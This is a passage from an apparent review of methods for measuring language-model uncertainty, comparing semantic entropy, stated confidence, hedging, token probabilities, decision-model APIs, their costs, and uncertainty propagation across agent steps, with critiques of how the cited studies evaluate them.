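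Wang and Zhang suggest that GPT-5 mini varies its wording more, so answers with the same meaning look different. Its stated confidence was also the most informative of the four models'. One model is weak evidence for a trend, and GPT-5 mini's CoQA results include only about 25 wrong answers, so each AUROC there has a margin of error of about 9 points. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, which have many more wrong answers, the single distribution still beat semantic entropy by 12.5 and 6.6 points respectively.

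### Multiple-choice questions

On TruthfulQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 69.2%, compared with 75.8% for a single number, 79.5% for a single distribution and 84.4% for the averaged distribution. Semantic entropy misses mistakes that a model repeats, such as misconceptions. SteerConf, which also depends on agreement, fell to 76.5%.

Two methods designed for multiple choice did best. In T3 (85.8%), the model writes an argument for each option and assigns probabilities after reading them all. UF Calibration (85.6%) combines the spread of sampled answers with a test of whether the model picks an option again after another is replaced with "all other options are wrong". Their lead over the averaged distribution is small, and T3 can also lower accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 66% of the questions right under T3 and about 80% under most other methods, perhaps because arguments for wrong options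 misled it.

The distribution prompts again had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.09 from one reply and 0.06 from five, compared with 0.13 for T3 and 0.12 for UF Calibration.

### Two verdicts on hedging

Confidence expressed in words was the weakest form of stated confidence in this comparison, but Tao and colleagues found the opposite in their 2025 study of 80 models on MMLU-Pro. They compared three scores from the same reply: the average token probability, the model's stated confidence from 0 to 100, and the hedging in its explanation ("probably", "might"). On average, hedging had the best AUROC and the lowest ECE, each by roughly 10%.

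The two studies turned words into scores differently. Wang and Zhang had the model choose from a fixed set of phrases and looked up a number for each. Tao and colleagues let the model hedge in its own words, then had Llama 4 Maverick read the question and the whole reply except the stated number, and rate how certain the reply sounded.

The second procedure can detect more than hedging. Tao and colleagues found that small models often ignored the instructions or left out any sign of uncertainty, and that Llama 4 gave such replies low confidence. Most of these replies were wrong, so the score looked good for reasons unrelated to the small models' own uncertainty. Llama 4 also answers 79% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, so it may have given wrong answers lower ratings because they were wrong, even though the prompt told it to judge only how certain they sounded. The researchers tested Llama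 4 on sentences with a single hedging phrase, which would not reveal this problem.

Results for individual models support this explanation. The table gives AUROCs in percent.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Average token probability | Stated number | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 24.8 | 57.0 | 52.6 | 76.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 26.3 | 48.6 | 49.5 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.9 | 53.9 | 59.9 | 75.5 |
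| GPT-4.1 | 79.1 | 68.4 | 74.8 | 74.8 |
| Grok 3 | 77.4 | 70.3 | 79.0 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek reasoning model | 84.6 | – | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | 88.0 | 76.1 | 77.8 | 76.2 |

Hedging scored about 75% for almost every model, including the weak ones. The stated number was close to useless for the weakest models but as good as hedging or slightly better for the strongest. Hedging scored higher on average because many of the 80 models were small. Wang and Zhang tested mostly stronger models and found only a small gap between the fixed phrases and a number (69.8% against 72.2%). The two studies' results for capable models are therefore much closer than their conclusions suggest.

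### Post-training and reasoning in Qwen3

Tao and colleagues also concluded that post-training improved all three scores in Qwen3, which seemed to conflict with other evidence on calibration. Their full results are more mixed. The table averages the six model sizes they tested both before and after post-training.

| Score | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained | AUROC (%), base | AUROC (%), post-trained |
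|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.36 | 0.41 | 57.1 | 64.1 |
| Stated number | 0.45 | 0.40 | 60.1 | 65.8 |
| Hedging | 0.31 | 0.30 | 74.2 | 74.8 |

Post-training worsened the calibration of token probabilities at all six model sizes but improved their ranking of answers at five. This explains most of the apparent conflict with earlier work. The numerical confidence that models stated improved in both calibration and ranking at every size.

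Switching on Qwen3's reasoning mode made a larger difference. For the 14-billion-parameter model, it raised the AUROC of the average token probability from 70.0% to 80.9% and the AUROC of the stated number from 70.4% to 75.0%. Accuracy rose from 63% to 83%. With reasoning on, the average token probability ranked answers best in five of the eight Qwen3 models.

In a smaller test, Tao and colleagues asked Qwen3 models, with reasoning mode off, each question ten more times and measured how often the new answers agreed with the original. Agreement had the lowest ECE of all the methods at every size, but its advantage in AUROC depended on the model. At 8 billion parameters, agreement and hedging both scored about 73%, while at 32 billion, agreement reached 81.7% and hedging 70.5%. Repeated sampling may have helped the smallest models less because they often contradict themselves even when they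 happen to be right.

All three scores also ranked answers better in mathematics, physics, biology and health than in law, history, philosophy and psychology. For hedging, the average AUROC was more than 10% higher in the first group. All three scores are therefore likely to work less well in a legal assistant than their overall averages suggest.

### Long reasoning about science

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) focused mainly on calibration in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*. They collected 685,000 long replies from open-weight chat and reasoning models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using seven datasets that ranged from school science to graduate-level physics and chemistry. The replies were long because the models reasoned step by step, but each ended in a short answer that a program could check. For multiple-choice questions,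 the model judged each option separately as right or wrong, which prevented it from favoring a letter or a position.

The best-calibrated score was how often the same answer appeared in ten replies. The confidence percentages that models stated clustered on a few high values, and in the chat models they showed no meaningful relationship to accuracy. They were somewhat better in reasoning models, especially OpenAI's gpt-oss on the hardest questions. P(True) was close to 1 for nearly every answer in several models, perhaps because having just argued for a conclusion biases a model toward judging it true.

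Müller and colleagues judge stated confidence much more harshly than Wang and Zhang do. The prompts probably explain part of the difference. Müller and colleagues asked for a single probability after the model had answered, not a distribution over alternatives. Their questions also required more reasoning, and earlier work had found that stated confidence does poorly on mathematics. They judged the scores mainly from calibration plots, which can look flat even when a score ranks answers slightly better than chance.

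According to Müller and colleagues, the studies built on LM-Polygraph, an open-source toolkit for comparing uncertainty methods, consider only selective prediction and rank methods by a single statistic, the prediction rejection ratio. This measures how much the quality of the remaining answers improves as a system withholds its least confident ones. The ratio can be used to rank methods whose scores are not probabilities, but it does not measure calibration.

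As part of a systematic review, Abbasli and colleagues tested seven methods on three question-answering datasets. Step-by-step reasoning tended to improve calibration, and so did rescaling Mistral 7B's scores. Calibration was worse on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The researchers attribute this to the questions being difficult, ambiguous and different from the training data.

### Token probabilities against sampling

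Wang and Zhang left out methods that need token probabilities. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) included them in a comparison of 21 methods on Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3, covering trivia, mathematics and programming. It ranked the methods by average performance on seven measures. When the models answered without reasoning, the degree and eigenvalue scores, which compare the meanings of sampled answers, came first. Sequence likelihood came next and was the best method that needs only one answer.

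The overall ranking conceals large differences between tasks and models, as the AUROCs below show (in percent).

| Score | TriviaQA, Qwen3 1.7B | TriviaQA, Qwen3 4B | Programming, Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree score | 69.9 | 75.7 | 54.6 |
| Semantic entropy | 69.9 | 75.3 | 53.1 |
| Sequence likelihood | 67.6 | 84.7 | 56.1 |
| P(True) | 65.0 | 85.8 | 70.3 |
| Stated confidence | 57.7 | 73.1 | 66.0 |

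The degree score never beat all four of the other methods by a visible margin. For Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, P(True) and sequence likelihood beat it by about 10 points with far less computation. On programming problems, asking the model to assess its own code worked better than comparing several versions, presumably because two correct programs can look different. There were only 164 programming problems, so the AUROCs on them have a margin of error of about 8 points.

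The way Ou and colleagues combined the seven measures also affects how the methods rank. Two of the measures are the area under a curve of accuracy as the system withholds more answers and the area under the risk-coverage curve. Risk is one minus accuracy, so the two areas add up to almost exactly 100% for every method, and the average counts the same information twice. The average also gives fixed weights to calibration and to how well a method ranks answers, and these weights may not suit a particular user. On TriviaQA, for example, P(True) for Qwen3 4B had the best AUROC but an ECE of 0.53, so it would suit a user with labelled answers for recalibration but mislead one without them.

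### The same number of tokens

Sampling methods usually use more computation than asking a model to state its confidence once, so part of their advantage could come from the extra computation. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, gave both methods the same computation budget. They tested a 32-billion-parameter model, trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, on 270 questions from five datasets. For semantic entropy, the model gave ten short answers without reasoning. For stated confidence, it reasoned first, and whenever it stopped too early, a program added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

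| Questions and method | Average tokens | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All: stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 39 | 56 |
| All: stated confidence, reasoning | 223 | 55 | 72 |
| All: semantic entropy | 218 | 37 | 88 |
| Facts: stated confidence, no reasoning | 16 | 51 | 66 |
| Facts: stated confidence, reasoning | 223 | 53 | 84 |
| Facts: semantic entropy | 177 | 47 | 89 |
| Mathematics: stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 27 | 59 |
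| Mathematics: stated confidence, reasoning | 222 | 56 | 73 |
| Mathematics: semantic entropy | 241 | 25 | 86 |

On factual questions, about 200 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC of stated confidence by 18 points, to within 5 points of semantic entropy, although accuracy barely changed. The remaining gap could be due to chance, because the test had only 270 questions. On mathematics, semantic entropy still led by 13 points, and stated confidence needed about 3,500 tokens to come close.

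But in the mathematics comparison, reasoning lowered the AUROC while raising accuracy from about 25% to 56%. The system without reasoning could match that accuracy by withholding answers, but it could then show at most 45% of them, even with a perfect confidence score. A developer would do better to let the model reason and accept the lower AUROC. Errors are also easier to detect when a model does mathematics without any working, because its guesses vary widely.

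Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no internal confidence to report and can estimate its uncertainty only by writing out alternatives. Their evidence is that GPT-4o mini, when given the reasoning, predicted the first model's errors almost as well as that model's own stated confidence did (84% against 85% after about 3,400 tokens). This shows that the written reasoning contains most of the information in the stated confidence, but the network could still have held some information about its uncertainty before writing. Probes find such information in hidden states, and even without reasoning the stated confidence had an AUROC of 66% on factual questions.

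### What distorts these rankings

A method can rank well because of how researchers built the test, including how long the answers are. Claim-conditioned probability, like sequence likelihood, multiplies together the scores of all the tokens in a reply. Müller and colleagues found that it fell to nearly zero for long replies, whether they were right or wrong.

Answer length can also inflate a method's score. This may have happened when Nguyen and colleagues graded answers by word overlap and found that likelihood beat semantic entropy. The risk is one reason to prefer a language model as the grader.

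Language models make grading mistakes too. Let $a$ be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $b$ the share of those marked wrong that really are wrong. If the mistakes are unrelated to the confidence score, the measured AUROC is

$$\frac{1}{2} + (a + b - 1)\Big(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - \frac{1}{2}\Big)$$

If a grader is wrong about 5% of answers, a score with a true AUROC of 85% has a measured AUROC of 80% when the model is right 70% of the time ($a$ is 0.98 and $b$ is 0.89). When the model is right 95% of the time, half of the answers marked wrong are really right, and the measured AUROC falls to 67%. Grading errors may therefore partly explain the low AUROCs for GPT-5 mini on CoQA. They also make uncertainty harder to measure in better models, because a smaller share of the answers marked wrong are really wrong.

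Random grading mistakes like these pull every method's score toward 50%, but a method can gain an advantage when its mistakes are related to the grader's. Podolak and Verma used GPT-4o mini both to group answers by meaning and to grade them. If the model treats two phrasings of the same answer as different, it may split that answer into two groups, which raises semantic entropy, and also mark a correct answer wrong because its wording differs from the reference. The high entropy then counts as a successful prediction of an error.

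Relying on ECE alone can also mislead, since even a constant score can have a low ECE. Müller and colleagues show calibration plots for two scores, one that rises with accuracy and one that is almost unrelated to it, and the first has the higher (worse) ECE. Similarly, in Wang and Zhang's results, GPT-5 mini's single stated number had a lower ECE on CoQA than on HotpotQA (0.01 compared with 0.12), but its AUROC was also lower (68% compared with 83%).

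A Brier score is informative only when compared with the score from giving every answer the same confidence. On CoQA, the model's stated confidence scored 0.041, and a constant equal to the model's accuracy of 95.6% would have scored 0.042. On HotpotQA, the stated confidence scored 0.17, well below the 0.23 from a constant. Judged only by ECE or the raw Brier score, the stated confidence seems to work better on CoQA, where it was hardly better than a constant.

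An uncertainty score tested only on readable replies may look better than it would in use, because a deployed system also has to handle the unreadable ones. Tao and colleagues dropped an average of 17% of replies because a program couldn't find an answer or a confidence in them, and for Qwen3 0.6B they dropped up to 5,000 of about 12,000. Some reasoning models reached the length limit before finishing, which probably happens more often on hard questions. For Qwen3 235B with reasoning, the paper reports an accuracy of 67% in its text and 88% in its full results. The gap might come from counting dropped replies as wrong in one figure and leaving them out of the other.

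Most of these datasets also treat one answer, or one set of equivalent answers, as correct, which favors methods that measure disagreement. Semantic entropy is high when a model alternates between several good answers, as it might when asked to name a prime number below ten. A grader that accepts only one of them will mark the others wrong, so the high entropy seems to have predicted an error. If the grader accepts them all, the same entropy counts as a false alarm. This may affect even a standard trivia test, since Abbasli and colleagues say that uncertainty on TriviaQA comes largely from ambiguous questions and answers.

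Wang and Zhang want benchmarks designed from the start to test uncertainty, covering conversations and agents as well as single questions. An agent can fail because it misread a search result or stuck to a bad plan, and a distribution over candidate answers does not capture such mistakes.

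## When do developers choose a direct prompt over a more complex method?

On open-ended questions, the methods that did best in side-by-side tests mostly used several replies to the same question. A developer may still ask the model once for a confidence score, for practical reasons. Some of the strongest models do not return token probabilities, every extra reply costs money, and a prompt takes minutes to write.

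Nobody seems to have surveyed developers to count how many use each method. The available evidence is product documentation, customer statements that vendors selected, and posts by individual developers. These sources are better evidence of which methods are easy to adopt than of which ones most developers have adopted.

### Products that return a probability

Decision models, a new kind of product, are the clearest sign of demand. They take a text and a question with a fixed set of answers and return a probability. Husain and Saha (2026) say in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* that the startup TypeSafe began the trend with its model Jev, and that Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI followed. Google and the database company Snowflake now have versions too.

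OpenAI's version, the Decisions API, can return the probability that a condition is true, a choice from the developer's list, or a score on a rubric. In *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, Willison (2026) asks whether a photograph of two pelicans contains any mammals, and the API returns a probability of 0.0.

Using a decision model is much like direct prompting, since the developer writes one question and reads one number. But the developer has to list the possible answers in advance, so the model can't write a free-text answer. It could still judge an answer that another model wrote, much as P(True) does.

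Customers say they use the scores to decide which results a person should check. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) quotes a manager at the document company Box, which uses the API to classify business documents and sends the less certain cases to reviewers. In Box's test on 30 insurance certificates, the API routed them about five times faster than OpenAI's ordinary interface, with the same accuracy. Thirty cases are too few to show whether low confidence identifies the mistakes, and the quotation comes from OpenAI's publicity. Snowflake's *Cortex AI Functions* advertises the same use, with uncertain results going to human review or a fallback.

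### Which interfaces return token probabilities?

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request the log probabilities of tokens only if they turn reasoning off by setting the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that setting, but developers cannot get token probabilities from GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol because those models do not. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists the missing log probabilities among the changes to consider when moving to GPT-6 Astra.

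A developer who wants token probabilities from GPT-6 Sol has to switch reasoning off, and the lost accuracy can far outweigh the benefit of a better confidence score. In tests by Tao and colleagues, reasoning raised Qwen3 14B's accuracy by 20 points.

Developers also can't set the temperature when reasoning is on. They can still send the same question several times, but they have less control over how much the answers vary.

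Users on OpenAI's developer forum wrote in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* that no OpenAI reasoning model had returned log probabilities since o1-preview, and one asked for other ways to score confidence. Switching reasoning off did not always restore them. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer wanted to use token probabilities as a simple confidence score for classification labels, but the interface returned an empty list whenever the developer also required a fixed data format for the reply.

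The software between the developer and the model can also drop the probabilities. According to an undated reply in the Google forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Gemini did not support them through its OpenAI-compatible interface, though this may have changed. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *UQLM* that some connectors in LangChain, a popular library for calling models from many providers, do not pass them on.

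Cost is a more likely reason than restricted access for a developer to ask these models once instead of five times. Restricted access rules out using token probabilities and probes, but repeated sampling needs only the text of the answers.

### What extra answers cost

If an answer is 2,000 tokens long, stating a confidence adds about 10 tokens, while generating five more answers adds 10,000. The table shows the cost in US dollars for a million such answers, at the standard prices in OpenAI's changelog. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50.

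| Item | Tokens per answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer itself | 2,000 written | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Stated number in the same reply | 10 written | 100 | 5 |
| Stated number in a second message | 2,000 read, 10 written | 4,100 | 205 |
| Five more answers | 10,000 written | 100,000 | 5,000 |

These sums leave out the question and any reasoning before the answer. Counting the reasoning would widen the gap, because the model repeats it for every extra answer. Sending the requests at the same time reduces the delay but not the cost.

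Comparing the answers also costs money. Six answers form 15 pairs, and having GPT-6 Luna read them all would cost about $6,000 per million questions. That is small compared with the price of five more answers from GPT-6.1 Sol, but slightly more than five more from GPT-6 Luna would cost.

Using a decision model costs more than asking a model to state its confidence as a number, but less than repeated sampling. Willison reports that the Decisions API charges 10 cents per million input tokens and nothing for output. Judging a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost about 200 dollars, while generating five more answers to each question with GPT-6.1 Sol would cost 500 times as much. But the judge would be GPT-6 Luna, which is less capable than Sol and may not recognise its mistakes.

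Wang and Zhang list 35 black-box methods with the relative amount of computing each needs. Only six are rated below "medium", and five of those are forms of stated confidence. But five extra answers from GPT-6 Luna cost only half a cent, so a developer with a few thousand questions a month probably cares more about the effort a method takes than its price.

### Keeping up with new models

A direct prompt needs no labelled answers or second model, and it usually still works when the provider replaces the model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on September 22, 2026, and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. A developer who had fitted a recalibration curve to GPT-6 Sol's answers would have needed new labelled answers for GPT-6.1 Sol. A model can also change while keeping the same name. On September 25, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, and advised developers who use images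 to rerun their evaluations.

The prompt's advantage here is smaller than it seems. The prompt will still produce a number after such a change, but a stated confidence of 80% may correspond to a different accuracy from before, and a developer who never collected labelled answers won't notice.

Some developers seem not to check their threshold, even when the product is built around probabilities. Husain and Saha have seen people use the default of 0.50 without testing it on their own task. They describe a model that gives every failure a score of 0.40 and everything else 0.10. These scores separate the two groups perfectly, but a threshold of 0.50 would miss every failure.

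Husain and Saha tested six decision models on 100 records of conversations and actions from an apartment-leasing agent, which people had marked as passing or failing. The task was to find the failures, such as a booking that did not go through. They wanted a threshold for each model at which at least 80% of the flagged records were real failures and the model caught at least 80% of all failures. Only Perplexity's Decider, Liquid's d1-ultra and OpenAI's Decisions API had such a threshold. With only 100 records, a model close to the 80% limits could have met or missed them by chance.

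Vendors present these probabilities as ready to use. *Gemini Decisions API* (Choi and Yu, 2026) calls Google's decisions "calibrated". But an independent test of a rival product, Jev, suggests that developers should check the probabilities first. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026), Jev sorted customer messages into 77 categories. It was right 97.5% of the time when it gave a probability of 1.0, but only 44% of the time when it gave one between 0.6 and 0.7. A threshold of 0.50 would therefore have let through a group of answers that were more often wrong than right. Fitting one temperature to 50 labelled messages cut the calibration error by a third.

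### Public benchmarks also ask

Stated confidence is a standard way to measure calibration in public benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. OpenAI researchers have also asked models to state their confidence as a percentage on SimpleQA and on BrowseComp, whose questions require long web searches. Asking for confidence is the only single-reply method that works on every model that returns text, so it is the natural choice for comparing open and closed models.

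In April 2025, Han, Lee and colleagues reported in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* that these two reasoning models had much lower calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam than earlier models. Both models are now several generations old.

A model's calibration error can fall on such a hard test because it answers more questions correctly, even if it is no better at judging its answers. A model that always states 90% confidence has a calibration error of 80 points when it gets 10% of the questions right and 60 points when it gets 30% right. In both cases, its stated confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Reporting AUROC alongside calibration error would show this, because AUROC would stay at 0.5.

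### Are stated scores "completely useless"?

Developers disagree about the value of a model's stated confidence. A blog post that circulated in July 2026 said it was, as far as its author could tell, "completely useless" and recommended training a classifier instead. In the same month, tianpan.co's *your models confidence score is a vibe not a probability* (2026) argued that the scores cluster so close to the top of the scale that they barely rank answers. It was almost as critical of token probabilities, saying that they measure confidence in the wording rather than the fact.

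Several developers thought the blog post overstated its case, and one noted that research the post cited had found useful information in models' judgments of their own answers. A developer in finance said that high and low scores had been accurate about 90% of the time and building a classifier was too much work for the benefit. Another suggested treating a score from 1 to 5 as a set of labels and measuring how often each one was right.

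Others had given up on confidence scores. A developer who extracted data from transcripts got better results by having the model cite line numbers, which a person can check. Someone in healthcare described patient-intake software that put a confidence score on each of more than 200 answers, but the nurses completing the forms could not tell what the difference between 90% and 70% meant for their work.

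These are opinions and anecdotes about different models and tasks, and hardly anyone gave measurements. The claim that stated confidence is "completely useless" is hard to reconcile with Wang and Zhang's tests, in which GPT-5 mini's single stated number had an AUROC of 77%. The complaint about clustering has better support, and it matters most to developers who apply a fixed threshold, such as 80%, without checking it. The nurses' problem would remain even with perfect calibration, because a probability helps little without a rule for acting on it.

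### Software that makes other methods easier

Toolkits reduce the programming needed for the more complex methods. UQLM, a free Python package from the US health company CVS Health, generates answers and scores them in one step. Having it compare five extra answers to each question takes three lines of code. It gives every answer a score from 0 to 1, using one of four kinds of method:

- Black-box scorers compare repeated answers and work with any chat model.
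- White-box scorers use token probabilities, and most need no extra answers.
- Judges are models that rate a finished answer, on a scale of two, three or five levels or with any number from 0 to 1.
- Ensembles take a weighted average of other scores. The default combines agreement among answers with the model's rating of its own answer.

Developers who have an answer key can let the package choose the ensemble's weights. LM-Polygraph is an older toolkit built around Hugging Face, a platform for open models. Bouchard and colleagues consider it a valuable collection but think it could be easier for non-specialists to use. They wrote a competing package, so they have an interest in that judgment.

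Such software doesn't reduce the price of extra answers, and it can't supply token probabilities that a provider withholds. It also makes it easy to produce scores between 0 and 1 that look like probabilities. If two of ten answers disagree with the rest, that doesn't mean the chance of error is 20%, so these scores need testing on labelled answers as much as the model's stated confidence does.

### When a more complex method is worth it

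Extra answers are easier to justify when an undetected error costs more. Five more answers from GPT-6.1 Sol cost 10 cents per question. If they reveal two more errors per 100 questions than the model's stated confidence would, each extra error caught costs 5 dollars. That is expensive for film recommendations but cheap for insurance claims, and it excludes the time people spend checking false alarms. The figure of two errors is hypothetical. A developer would have to measure the actual gain, which could be zero on questions where the model keeps repeating the same mistake.

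*A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, a post by an engineering leader, argues that in aerospace a model that is overconfident about wrong answers can be catastrophic, so its confidence has to match its accuracy. Direct prompting can supply a confidence score for such a system, but developers still have to test that score.

A developer who promises customers a maximum error rate needs a set of answers from the actual application, each labelled correct or incorrect. An uncertainty score computed without such labels can't support that promise, however many answers it uses. Once the developer has the labels, they may find that it is good enough to ask the model for its confidence and recalibrate the number it gives.

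High volume makes labels affordable. If an expert charges 2 dollars to mark an answer, 1,000 labels cost 2,000 dollars. That is 2 dollars per answer when spread over 1,000 answers, but 0.2 cents per answer when spread over a million, compared with 10 cents for five extra answers from GPT-6.1 Sol.

Some companies already have labels, such as a support system's records of which team resolved each ticket (Levin, 2026, *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai*). Developers can use such records to set a threshold, as OpenAI's guide recommends, but Levin advises first checking that they are correct and record the same thing the model is asked to predict. For example, a ticket may have ended up with the billing team because the right team was busy.

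Developers who run open-weight models have more options that require little extra computation per answer. They can read token probabilities even when the model reasons, or train a probe on its hidden states. The main drawback of a probe is that it requires labelled answers, and developers need new ones when they switch models or their users' questions change.

### Long agent tasks

An agent works through a task in many steps, and later steps may depend on earlier results. If a task takes 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is about 36%. This estimate is pessimistic because real agents can notice and correct mistakes, but a confidence score for the last step alone would leave out most of the risk.

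Rerunning a whole task to measure uncertainty is expensive. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens with GPT-6.1 Sol costs 2 dollars in output, so five more runs cost 10 dollars. Stating a confidence after each of 20 steps costs a fifth of a cent. Some actions, such as sending a payment, also can't safely be repeated. Checking individual steps before the agent acts is often more practical. The software company Datadog says it uses the Decisions API to score the risk of commands that agents write.

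Even with a score for each step, developers must still decide what to pass to the next one. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LProp* that if a step passes on only its result, the next may treat a guess as a fact. Adding a score such as 60% shows that the result is uncertain but not what the alternatives are. Writing out the alternatives in full preserves them, but every later step then has to read that text.

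Their method passes on a list of candidate answers. Each candidate $i$ has a weight $w_i$ and a compressed version of the hidden state behind it. When new evidence arrives, a trained network computes an adjustment $\rho_i$ for each candidate. In the simplest version, the new weights are

$$w_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{w_i\, e^{\rho_i}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{\rho_j}}$$

Suppose three candidates have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and new evidence supports only the second, with an adjustment of 1.5. The weights become 0.29, 0.66 and 0.05, so the agent changes its answer. It could not have made this change with only the first answer and its score of 60%.

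Shi and colleagues compared LProp with four other ways of tracking uncertainty across steps. SAUP and TRACER combine the scores of individual steps, and UProp samples alternative decisions. AUQ is closest to direct prompting because it stores the agent's confidence and explanations in a text memory and has the agent reconsider when necessary. The table gives AUROCs in percent on two sets of yes-or-no questions.

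| Method | BoolQ, Qwen3 8B | BoolQ, Mistral 7B | StrategyQA, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAUP | 59.0 | 57.9 | 50.7 |
| TRACER | 50.8 | 47.3 | 54.0 |
| UProp | 55.8 | 57.6 | 46.2 |
| AUQ | 70.4 | 41.9 | 60.1 |
| LProp | 79.6 | 76.6 | 68.7 |

AUQ came second with Qwen but did worse than guessing with Mistral, so its value seems to depend heavily on the model. LProp did best throughout and used the fewest tokens on average, but it learned from questions with known answers, which probably accounts for part of its lead. The test was also much simpler than real agent work. One model received private evidence about an ordinary question and passed its candidate answers to a second model, which then received further evidence.

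LProp also needs the model's hidden states, so developers can't use it for an agent built on a closed model. For such an agent, the easiest way to carry uncertainty from one step to the next is to have the model write down its confidence, the main alternatives and what would change its answer.
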